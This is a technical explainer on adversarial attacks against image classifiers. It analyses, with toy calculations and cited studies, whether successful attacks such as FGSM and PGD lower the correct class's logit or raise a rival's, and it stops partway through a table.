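# How Class Scores Change When Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers Succeed

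## Logits, confidence and gradient-based attacks

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers usually measure an attack by how often it changes the label, but a classifier computes a score for every class, and an attack changes all of these scores. The wrong class may end up with the highest score because the correct class's score falls, because its own score rises, or both. Researchers disagree about which happens and why.

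### From an image to a probability

A neural-network classifier consists of a feature extractor and a final linear layer. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The final layer turns these features into one raw score per class, called a logit. Each class has its own list of weights, and the layer computes the class's logit by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding the products. The logit of class i is zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x), where x is the image, f(x) its features and wᵢ the weights of the class. In *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, Xuan, Zhu and Li (2023) interpret the weights as a prototype of the class, so that the logit measures how closely the image's features match it.

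Take a toy classifier with two features and three classes, and a picture of a cat whose features are (2, 1). If the weights are (2, 1) for cat, (0, 3) for dog and (1, −1) for ship, the logits are 5, 3 and 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Cross-entropy loss for this label |
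|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 148.41 | 0.867 | 0.143 |
| Dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.117 | 2.143 |
| Ship | 1 | 2.72 | 0.016 | 4.143 |

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that class, 0.867. The margin is the correct-class logit minus the largest other logit, 5 − 3 = 2. The cross-entropy loss in the last column is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a stated label. The loss is small when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training lowers this loss on the correct labels.

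Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these quantities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the predicted label but changes the confidence. Doubling all three logits, to 10, 6 and 2, raises the confidence in cat to 0.982, and halving them lowers it to 0.665. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this property in a defence that multiplies the logits by a random positive factor. This leaves the label unchanged but disturbs the scores that an attacker without access to the model's internals has to rely on.

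Confidence depends partly on the overall scale of the logits, and it need not match the chance that the label is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared confidence with accuracy on clean images. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, it should get 80 right. The 110-layer network they tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy. A model can therefore be highly confident in a wrong label even without an attack.

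### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an image that is close to a correctly classified one but receives a different label. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a chosen distance measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three widely used distance measures. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each pixel value as a coordinate. The L∞ distance, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε.

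The choice of distance measure affects which changes to an image count as small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If every value shifts by 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, then after rescaling to the range 0 to 1 the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is about 1.74. Turning a single grey-scale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both measures, so the first change is far smaller under L∞ but larger under L2. Carlini and Wagner regard none of these measures as a perfect match for human perception.

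The altered image must stay within the budget ε and remain a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and the maximum. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any valid image within distance ε of the original for which the largest score belongs to a class other than the correct one.

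That definition describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a software tutorial, gives the example of a ship that the model must label a dog. The untargeted attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss on the correct label, which starts at 0.143 in the cat example. The targeted attacker looks for the change that minimises the loss on the target label, which starts at 4.143 if the target is ship and 2.143 if it is dog.

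Attackers also choose their targets in different ways. One method always aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The reason, according to Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, is that in a data set with many similar classes an untargeted attack may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another, whereas a distant target forces a gross error, such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

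### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

In both problems, the attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would grow if that value increased slightly. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Calculating this gradient requires access to the model's internals.

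The fast gradient sign method is the simplest attack of this kind. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss for image x and correct label y, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 where the entry is 0. If three pixel values have gradient entries 0.03, −0.001 and 0.01 and the budget is 8, the step is +8, −8 and +8. The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry is thirty times smaller, because the max norm limits each value separately and moving one less would not let another move more. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 8 × (0.03 + 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.328, and no other change within the budget could raise it further. For a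 targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label and the plus sign with a minus sign.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used the same linear argument to explain how many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a score. When a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the signed step moves its output by ε × m × n. With a budget of 0.031 and an average weight of 0.01, that comes to about 1 for 3,072 inputs and about 47 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image. In their best-known example, a budget of 0.007 changed a classifier's label for an image from panda to gibbon. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one step with a budget of 0.25 made a shallow softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in the wrong labels. A deeper network mislabelled fewer of them, 89.4%, but with a higher average confidence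 of 97.6%.

The loss of a deep network is only roughly linear around an image, so a direction that was best at the start may be poor a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With xₜ for the image after t steps and α for the step size, the rule under the max norm is:

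xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under the max norm, this means clipping each pixel value separately. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With that budget, a pixel value of 100 can change only to values between 92 and 108. Four steps upward bring it to 108; a fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because pixel values can't be negative. Without the projection, twenty steps of 2 could move a value by 40, five times the budget. The attack may start from the original image or from a random point inside the budget.

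The extra steps in PGD make it a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One step of the fast gradient sign method reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) to 45.8%. PGD also makes it possible to record the logits after every step, which together form a trajectory that a one-step attack cannot provide.

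### When an attack succeeds

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin changes sign. Before the attack, the correct class has the largest logit and the margin is positive. Once another class's logit exceeds the correct class's, the margin is negative and the label is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also counts a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as an error. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target's logit exceeds every other one. If the attacker wanted a cat picture classified as a ship and the classifier labels it a dog, the margin has changed sign but the targeted attack has failed.

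Neither rule uses the loss that the attack raises, and that loss can be a misleading measure of success. With the correct class first, logits of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a cross-entropy loss of 1.03 and a correct label, while logits of 5, 5.1 and −10 give a lower loss, 0.74, and a wrong label. Wiyatno and colleagues warn that raising the loss by a given amount does not guarantee a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner preferred objectives that reach zero exactly when the attack succeeds, including one based on the difference between logits.

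In the cat example, the dog logit overtakes the cat logit once the change in the dog logit minus the change in the cat logit exceeds 2, the original margin. This depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can happen in several ways. All of them are possible in the toy classifier, depending on where the attack moves the two features.

If the features move from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), the correct class falls and dog stays where it was:

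| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 2 | 0.263 |
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 0.715 |
| Ship | 1 | −0.5 | 0.022 |

If they move to (1.5, 2), the correct class keeps its logit and dog rises past it:

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 5 | 0.269 |
| Dog | 3 | 6 | 0.730 |
| Ship | 1 | −0.5 | 0.001 |

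If they move to (2, 2.5), both rise, and dog rises more:

| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 6.5 | 0.269 |
| Dog | 3 | 7.5 | 0.731 |
| Ship | 1 | −0.5 | below 0.001 |

In all three tables, the margin ends at −1 and the probabilities after the attack are nearly the same, with the correct class falling from 0.867 to about 0.27. The correct logit, however, falls by 3 in one table, stays the same in another and rises by 1.5 in the last. Someone who recorded only the probabilities could not tell these cases apart. A claim that an attack "lowers the correct class" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the logit or the probability.

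Both scores can also change at once. With the features at (1, 1.5), cat's score falls to 3.5 while dog's rises to 4.5, a combination that Xuan and colleagues treat as a separate case. Dog can win even if its score falls, provided that cat's falls far enough to end up lower. But dog cannot overtake cat if dog's score doesn't rise and cat's doesn't fall. In a real network, the attacker can't set the features directly and can only change pixels within the budget. Which of these outcomes are possible therefore depends on the feature extractor, and which one the attack produces also depends on how it searches.

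There are three competing explanations for which case occurs. Xuan and colleagues attribute the common patterns mainly to greedy optimisation, in which each step takes the direction that improves the attack's objective fastest at the current point and so lowers the correct class's score. A second explanation, which starts from Croce and Hein's comparison of loss functions, is that the final scores follow from the attacker's objective and stopping rule. The third, which draws on *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), is that they result from the geometry of the attacked model, meaning how steeply, and in which directions, the correct logit and its rivals change around the image.

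## The view that greedy steps push the correct class down

Xuan and colleagues claim that in almost all successful attacks, the correct class's logit drops sharply, the adversarial class's logit usually rises, and the other logits barely change. They attribute this pattern to greedy optimisation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss supports that explanation better than their own argument does, but it doesn't guarantee the pattern, because an attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels.

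### Robust, non-robust and irrelevant features

Xuan and colleagues start from the features that the classifier extracts from an image, and divide them into useful and irrelevant ones. Useful features match the weights of the correct class closely enough to add at least a set amount to its logit. Irrelevant features are background noise that doesn't help the prediction. The useful features then split in two. Robust features add almost the same amount to the correct logit after the attack as before it, and non-robust features do not. With R, N and I for the robust, non-robust and irrelevant features:

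f(x) = R(x) + N(x) + I(x)

The robust features hardly change the correct logit and the irrelevant ones contribute little, so Xuan and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features account for nearly all of the change. If class 1 is the correct class, a the adversarial class and x′ the attacked image, the two changes are:

Δz₁ ≈ w₁ · [N(x′) − N(x)]

Δzₐ ≈ wₐ · [N(x′) − N(x)]

The toy classifier has weights (2, 1) for cat and (0, 3) for dog. If an attack moves the features from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), the first feature's contribution to the cat logit drops from 4 to 1, so that feature is non-robust. The second feature's contribution stays at 1, so that feature is robust. The cat logit falls by 3 and the dog logit doesn't change, which matches the formulas.

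The formula for the adversarial class can miss changes in that class's logit, because robust features are defined only by the weights of the correct class and can still affect other logits. If the attack moves the toy features from (2, 1) to (1.5, 2), their total contribution to the cat logit stays at 5, so together they count as robust. The formula then predicts no change in the dog logit, but it rises from 3 to 6. The formulas also don't determine the direction of the change, because a feature counts as non-robust whether its contribution to the correct class falls or rises.

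### How the two logits can change

Xuan and colleagues sort successful attacks into three cases, according to what happens to the correct class and the adversarial class:

| Correct-class logit | Adversarial-class logit | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The attack moves the features towards the adversarial class |
| Falls far | Stays level or falls slightly | The attack masks the features that identify the correct class |
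| Stays level or rises slightly | Rises far | The features come to match the adversarial class very closely; a rare case |

The words "far" and "slightly" follow from the margin between the two scores, which is 2 in the cat example. For dog to overtake cat, the cat score has to fall by more than 2.5 if the dog score falls by 0.5, and the dog score has to rise by more than 2.5 if the cat score rises by 0.5.

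The table lists every combination of signs that can reverse the margin, so any successful attack must fit one of them. The empirical claim is about how often each case occurs, and mainly that the correct class's score hardly ever stays the same or rises.

### The 99.69% figure

To support that claim, Xuan and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-20 and compared the logits before and after. In their example, a picture of a ship, the ship logit dropped steeply while the logit of a wrong class rose. In the main text, they say that the correct class's logit fell the most in 99.69% of successful attacks. In a figure caption in the supplement, they give the same percentage for a weaker claim, that the attack significantly suppressed the correct-class logit. Elsewhere in the supplement, they say only that most samples had a "great or mostly greatest decrease" in the correct class.

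These statements are not equivalent. If the cat logit falls by 4 and the ship logit by 5, the attack has suppressed cat, but ship has fallen more. The stronger statement compares classes with each other, so adding the same number to every logit would not change the result. The weaker one depends on the absolute level of the logits and on an unstated threshold for "significantly".

On either reading, the correct-class logit failed to fall in at most 0.31% of the successful attacks, so the case is rare for this attack and data set. Xuan and colleagues don't name the classifier they measured, so it is hard to tell how well the number applies to other models. They also compared only the original image with the final one, so a correct-class logit that rose at first but ended lower would count the same as one that fell throughout.

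Older measurements on MNIST also suggest that the correct class falls. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports the average largest logit for clean digits and after three attacks. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size, and DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest boundary between two labels. The correct-class logit cannot exceed the largest logit, so the drop between the clean and attacked averages is the minimum by which the average correct-class logit fell. The last column assumes that the averages cover the same digits and that the network labelled nearly all the clean ones correctly.

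| Images | Average largest logit | Smallest possible average fall of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 | – |
| Basic iterative method | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| DeepFool | 3.4 | 13.1 |

The explanation suggested in that work, which resembles the greedy view, is that an attacker may find it easier to lower the logits of the other classes than to raise the logit of the target class. The averages are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

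Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, also describe untargeted attacks as lowering the original class's probability until it is no longer the highest. They measured the entropy of the class probabilities on MNIST, which is 0 when one digit has all the probability and 3.32 bits when all ten share it equally. Without an attack, the entropy was around 0.0000001. After one fast-gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.2, it averaged 3.27 bits for images of the digit 1, so the ten digits had almost equal probabilities. A large fall in the correct class's logit would explain this more simply than nearly equal rises in the other nine, but entropy can't show which happened because it depends only on the differences between logits.

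### The push on the correct class

The best argument for the greedy view comes from the cross-entropy loss itself. In terms of the logits, the loss that an untargeted attacker raises is:

L = ln(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z₁

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives the rate at which the loss grows as that logit grows. For the correct class the rate is p₁ − 1, and for every wrong class j it is pⱼ. In other words, the gradient is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. For the cat picture, with logits 5, 3 and 1, this gives:

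| Class | Probability | Gradient of the loss in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 0.867 | −0.133 |
| Dog | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Ship | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient entries add up to 0. The downward push on the correct class therefore equals the sum of the upward pushes on the wrong classes. No wrong class gets a stronger push than the correct class, and each gets a much weaker push when there are several close rivals. With nine equally likely wrong classes, as there might be on CIFAR-10, each gets a ninth of the push on the correct class.

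Suppose that an attacker could change the logits directly and followed this gradient in very small steps. The three logits would always add up to 9, and the cat and dog logits would meet at 3.96:

| Class | Logit at the start | Logit when cat and dog meet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 5 | 3.96 | −1.04 |
| Dog | 3 | 3.96 | +0.96 |
| Ship | 1 | 1.09 | +0.09 |

Xuan and colleagues observed this pattern, in which the correct class changes most, the adversarial class rises, and the third class barely moves. This result is stronger than "the correct class falls the most", because the correct class is the only one that falls. Xuan and colleagues don't give this derivation. They cite a lemma by Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, as theoretical support, but the printed formula includes only the pushes on the wrong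 classes, not the one on the correct class.

### From logits to pixels

A real attacker changes pixels, and one pixel usually affects several logits at once. Let gᵢ be the gradient of logit i with respect to the image, a list with one number per pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by the push on its class:

∇ₓL = (p₁ − 1) g₁ + Σⱼ pⱼ gⱼ

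where the sum runs over the wrong classes. A plain gradient step changes the image by η∇ₓL, with η for the step size. If the step is small, each logit changes by about the inner product of its own gradient with that change. All of these changes can be written with a single matrix K, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ:

Δz ≈ η K q

Here q is the list of pushes, (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) in the example. The diagonal entries of K are the squared lengths of the gradients, so if one is large, a small change to the image can change that logit a lot. The other entries measure how much the gradients of two logits overlap. If K₁₂ is positive, pixel changes that raise the logit of class 2 tend to raise that of class 1 as well.

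With 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, K leaves the pushes as they are and the greedy pattern appears. Now suppose that the dog logit is more sensitive to the pixels than the cat logit and that the two overlap:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The push on cat lowers the cat logit by 0.133 × 1 = 0.133 per unit step, but the push on dog raises it by 0.117 × 1.5 = 0.176, for a net rise of 0.043. The dog logit rises by 0.117 × 4 − 0.133 × 1.5 ≈ 0.27. The margin shrinks and the loss grows, as the attacker wants, even though the logit for cat, the correct class, rises.

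If K stayed the same, cat's score would keep rising after the first step. Dog's score would catch up after rising by about 2.45, and by then cat's would have risen by about 0.45, even though every step followed the steepest direction for a plain gradient attack. In a real network, K changes as the image changes, so an attack may lower the correct class's score at one stage and raise it at another.

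A short calculation gives the condition for such a rise. The push on the correct class, 1 − p₁, equals the sum of the probabilities of the wrong classes. Substituting that sum into the formula for the correct logit gives:

Δz₁ ≈ η Σⱼ pⱼ (K₁ⱼ − K₁₁)

with the sum again running over the wrong classes. The correct logit can rise only if at least one bracket is positive, so some wrong class j must have K₁ⱼ greater than K₁₁. The overlap K₁ⱼ is the length of g₁ times the length of gⱼ times the cosine of the angle between them, and K₁₁ is the length of g₁ squared. Dividing both by the length of g₁ leaves:

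|gⱼ| cos θ > |g₁|

A cosine is never greater than 1, so gⱼ must be longer than g₁. In the example, the dog gradient has length 2, the cat gradient has length 1 and the cosine is 0.75, so the left side is 1.5. If the longer gradient were at right angles to the correct class's gradient, the cosine would be 0 and the correct logit would still fall. The rival's probability must also be high enough to outweigh the other wrong classes in the sum.

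The condition also supports the greedy view, because it rules out a rise in the correct class's logit whenever no wrong class has a longer gradient than the correct one. If all the gradients have the same length and every pair overlaps equally, the logits change in exact proportion to the pushes, because the pushes add up to 0 and the shared overlap cancels. For example, with 2 on the diagonal of K and 1 everywhere else, a unit step changes the logits by −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, the same numbers as before. So the greedy pattern requires the classes to be about equally sensitive, which depends on the model, but they don't have to respond to separate pixels.

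### How sign steps differ

PGD under the max norm takes sign steps instead of plain gradient steps, so a step of size α changes logit i by about:

Δzᵢ ≈ α gᵢ · sign(∇ₓL)

The size of each pixel's gradient no longer affects the step, so the change in the logits depends on how each gradient is spread over the individual pixels and isn't determined by K.

An image with only three pixel values could have logit gradients of (0.6, −0.8, 0) for cat, (1.96, −0.41, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1) for ship. Apart from rounding, their inner products give the same matrix as in the last example, so a plain gradient step raises the cat logit by 0.043. The loss gradient is (0.150, 0.059, 0.016). All three entries are positive, so a sign step raises the three pixel values equally. Per unit step, the logit of cat, the correct class, then changes by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the dog logit changes by 1.96 − 0.41 = 1.55.

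A sign step can also raise the correct logit where a plain gradient step would lower it. Suppose there are two classes, and the gradient is (1, 1, 1.5) for the correct class and (1.1, 1.1, 0) for the wrong one. The wrong class has the shorter gradient, 1.56 against 2.06, so a plain gradient step has to lower the correct logit. With two classes, the loss gradient points along the wrong class's gradient minus the correct one's, which is (0.1, 0.1, −1.5). A sign step therefore raises the first two pixel values and lowers the third. This raises the correct logit by 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the wrong one by 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2. A shorter wrong-class gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct logit falls under sign steps, which the PGD attacks behind the 99.69% figure use.

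Measurements of the average logit confirm that attacks on trained networks don't follow the simplest version of the greedy pattern. In that version, with plain steps and equally sensitive classes, the average would never change. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, attacks on MNIST lowered the average, and both the largest and the smallest logits fell. But in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) used ten PGD steps to attack all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the average logit rose in most cases.

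With 1,000 classes, a rise of 10 in one logit raises the average by only 0.01. Li and colleagues found a shift large enough to see in a simple histogram, so the logits of many classes must have changed, whereas Xuan and colleagues saw only small changes in the other classes on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method and PGD are nearly the same procedure and are greedy in the same way, yet the average fell in one experiment and rose in the other, so greedy steps alone don't determine whether the average rises or falls. These averages don't show what happened to the correct class on ImageNet, whose logit may have fallen while hundreds of others rose.

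### What "greedy" means

Whether greediness causes the pattern depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for different things.

The meaning of "greedy" closest to the claim of Xuan and colleagues is steepest local ascent without looking ahead. The steepest step follows the sign of the gradient under the max norm and the gradient itself under the L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner use the word in this sense when they call gradient descent a greedy search that can get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. They address this by starting from several random points near the original image.

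Steepest ascent can find the same image as an exhaustive search. Suppose that the logits in the two-class example above are exactly linear in the pixels. The loss then depends only on the difference between the two logits, and a sign step that uses the whole budget gives the highest loss that any allowed image can reach. An attacker who checked every image within the budget would choose the same one, so the greediness of the search doesn't explain the rise in the correct logit.

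"Greedy" can also refer to picking pixels one after another. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced a targeted attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Carlini and Wagner call a greedy algorithm. The attacker calculates how strongly each pixel affects each class. A pixel qualifies if increasing it raises the target class and lowers the other classes combined, and its score is the product of the two effects. Few single pixels qualify, so Papernot and colleagues search for pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the target class by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1. Another lowers the target class by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9.

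The attacker changes the best pair, recalculates the scores and repeats until the target label appears or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues reached the target label in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. But their greedy rule doesn't require the correct class's score to fall. A pair that raised the target by 4.5 and the correct class by 1, while lowering the other eight digits by 6.9 in total, would qualify with the same score.

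Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, use the word for a different problem. They write that an attack with repeated sign steps "greedily moves" the image and so overfits the attacked model, meaning that the resulting image exploits peculiarities of that model and seldom fools another. Their remedy is momentum, which combines each new gradient with a running total of the earlier ones:

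vₜ₊₁ = μ vₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of v. The division by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops steps with unusually large gradients from dominating. If μ is 0, the attack becomes the ordinary repeated sign attack again. Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4:

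| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100% | 22.8% |
| Repeated sign steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% |

Both repeated attacks always worked on the attacked model, so momentum made no difference there, but it more than doubled success on the other model. Dong and colleagues report success rates, not logits, so their results support a claim about transfer between models but don't show that greedy steps lower the correct class's score.

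Xuan and colleagues examined only one of these meanings, steepest local ascent. They measured the logit changes that PGD-20 produces, but report no experiment that makes the attack more or less greedy. A researcher could run one by attacking the same images with several values of the momentum parameter μ, keeping the loss, budget and number of steps the same, and comparing the logit changes. If the correct class's logit fell just as often with strong momentum, greediness would be a poor explanation for the fall. Carlini and Wagner ran a similar comparison when they tried plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, a method that adapts its step sizes, within their own attack. They found that all three gave solutions of the same quality, although Adam was faster. But they judged quality by the size of the change to the image and the success rate, so the logits may still have differed.

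Xuan and colleagues write in a footnote that an attacker can design an attack that breaks the pattern by adding a regularisation term to the objective. This term could, for instance, penalise a fall in the correct-class logit. In their experiments, such attacks usually needed more computation and time and succeeded less often, though they give no figures. The footnote fits the idea that lowering the correct class is the easiest way to succeed. It also weakens the case for greediness as the cause, because the extra term changes the objective but the attack can still take the steepest step at every point.

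## The view that the attack's objective and stopping rule set the scores

On the second view, the attacker's objective explains the final scores better than the search method does. An attacker can search greedily for a high loss on the correct label, a high probability for a chosen label, or the smallest change that flips the prediction. In the formula Δz ≈ η K q from the previous section, the matrix K depends on the model and the image, while the list of pushes q depends only on the objective and the current logits. A new objective can therefore change the scores even when the model, the image and the greedy search stay the same.

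### The push on each logit

In this example, a classifier gives a cat picture logits of 10 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for ship. The probabilities are 0.9972, 0.0025 and 0.0003, and the margin is 6. The push on a logit is the rate at which the attacker's objective grows as that logit grows. In the table, class 1 is the correct class, t is the target class (here ship), j runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

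| Objective | Quantity the attacker raises | Push on cat, dog and ship |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −ln p₁ | −0.0028, 0.0025, 0.0003 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | ln pₜ | −0.997, −0.002, 1.000 |
| Margin loss | max zⱼ − z₁ | −1, 1, 0 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | (max zⱼ − z₁) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | −0.031, 0.125, −0.094 |
| Target logit | zₜ | 0, 0, 1 |
| Probability margin | max pⱼ − p₁ | −0.0053, 0.0049, 0.0003 |

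Untargeted cross-entropy pushes hardest on the correct class, as in the previous section, while targeted cross-entropy pushes hardest on the target class. Under the targeted loss, the push is 1 − pₜ on the target and −pᵢ on every other class i, so the upward push on the target equals all the downward pushes combined. An attacker using this loss should expect the target's score to change most.

The margin loss, one of the objectives Carlini and Wagner compared, depends only on the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that this loss is the sum of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy objectives when the target is that rival. The logarithm of the softmax denominator appears in both objectives with opposite signs, so it cancels.

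Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, so that multiplying all the logits by a positive number would not change the loss. In the example the DLR is −6/8 = −0.75, and it would still be −0.75 if every logit were ten times larger. The denominator also affects how strongly the loss pushes each logit. If D is the gap between the cat and ship logits, the derivatives of the loss are −(z₂ − z₃)/D² for cat, 1/D for dog and −(z₁ − z₂)/D² for ship. In the example, compared with the downward push on cat, the upward push on dog is four times as large and the downward push on ship is three times as large.

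Xie and colleagues' own objective, the probability margin, uses probabilities instead of logits. Its gradient is the sum of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient, weighted by p₁, and the targeted cross-entropy gradient, weighted by the rival class's probability.

Attackers can also skip the loss function and choose the pushes by hand. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) do this in the Hot/Cold attack, which they introduced in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. They give the target, or "hot", class a push equal to the absolute value of its logit, the correct, or "cold", class a push equal to minus its logit, and every other class a push of zero. With dog as the target, the pushes are −10 on cat, 4 on dog and 0 on any other class. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, turns these into a direction in pixel space. The push on cat is larger only because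 cat starts with the larger logit. Rozsa and colleagues note that any positive value for the hot class and any negative value for the cold one would give a useful direction, so an attacker could instead make the push on dog larger than the push on cat.

Wiyatno and colleagues found the original description of the gradient ambiguous. They suggest computing one direction for each of the two classes and keeping the one that reaches a wrong label sooner. That version would either raise the target class's score or lower the correct class's score, rather than doing both at once.

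### Trajectories under the same model

If an attacker could change the logits directly, in very small plain gradient steps, each objective would lead to a tie at different logit values. The table gives the logits when the cat logit equals that of the class overtaking it.

| Objective | Cat | Dog | Ship | Change in cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 6.93 | 6.93 | 2.14 | −3.07 |
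| Margin loss | 7.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| Probability margin | 6.97 | 6.97 | 2.06 | −3.03 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 7.74 | 7.74 | 0.53 | −2.26 |
| Hot/Cold, towards dog | 5.71 | 5.71 | 2.00 | −4.29 |
| Targeted cross-entropy, towards ship | 6.06 | 3.88 | 6.06 | −3.94 |
| Target logit, ship | 10.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

Xuan and colleagues reported that the correct class's score falls by more than any other class's score changes. This pattern appears under untargeted cross-entropy. Under DLR, however, the dog score rises by 3.74 while the cat score falls by 2.26, and under the target-logit objective, the cat score doesn't change. Every attacker in the table takes the steepest step at every point, so the differences come from the objective.

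In a real network, the objective can determine whether the correct class's logit rises or falls. In the previous section's example of overlapping gradients, the cat row of K was 1, 1.5 and 0. A unit step with the margin loss changes the cat logit by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it rises. With targeted cross-entropy towards ship, it falls by about 1.0. This example only partly supports the view that the objective sets the scores, because the overlap of 1.5 is a property of the model. If the gradients didn't overlap, none of the objectives above would raise the cat logit.

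### Pushes that fade and pushes that grow

The size of a push can change greatly during an attack. The next table gives the pushes on the cat and dog scores at the start, when the two are tied, and when dog leads by 6. The targeted attack aims for dog.

| Objective | Logits 10, 4, 2 | Logits 7, 7, 2 | Logits 4, 10, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.003, 0.002 | −0.502, 0.498 | −0.998, 0.997 |
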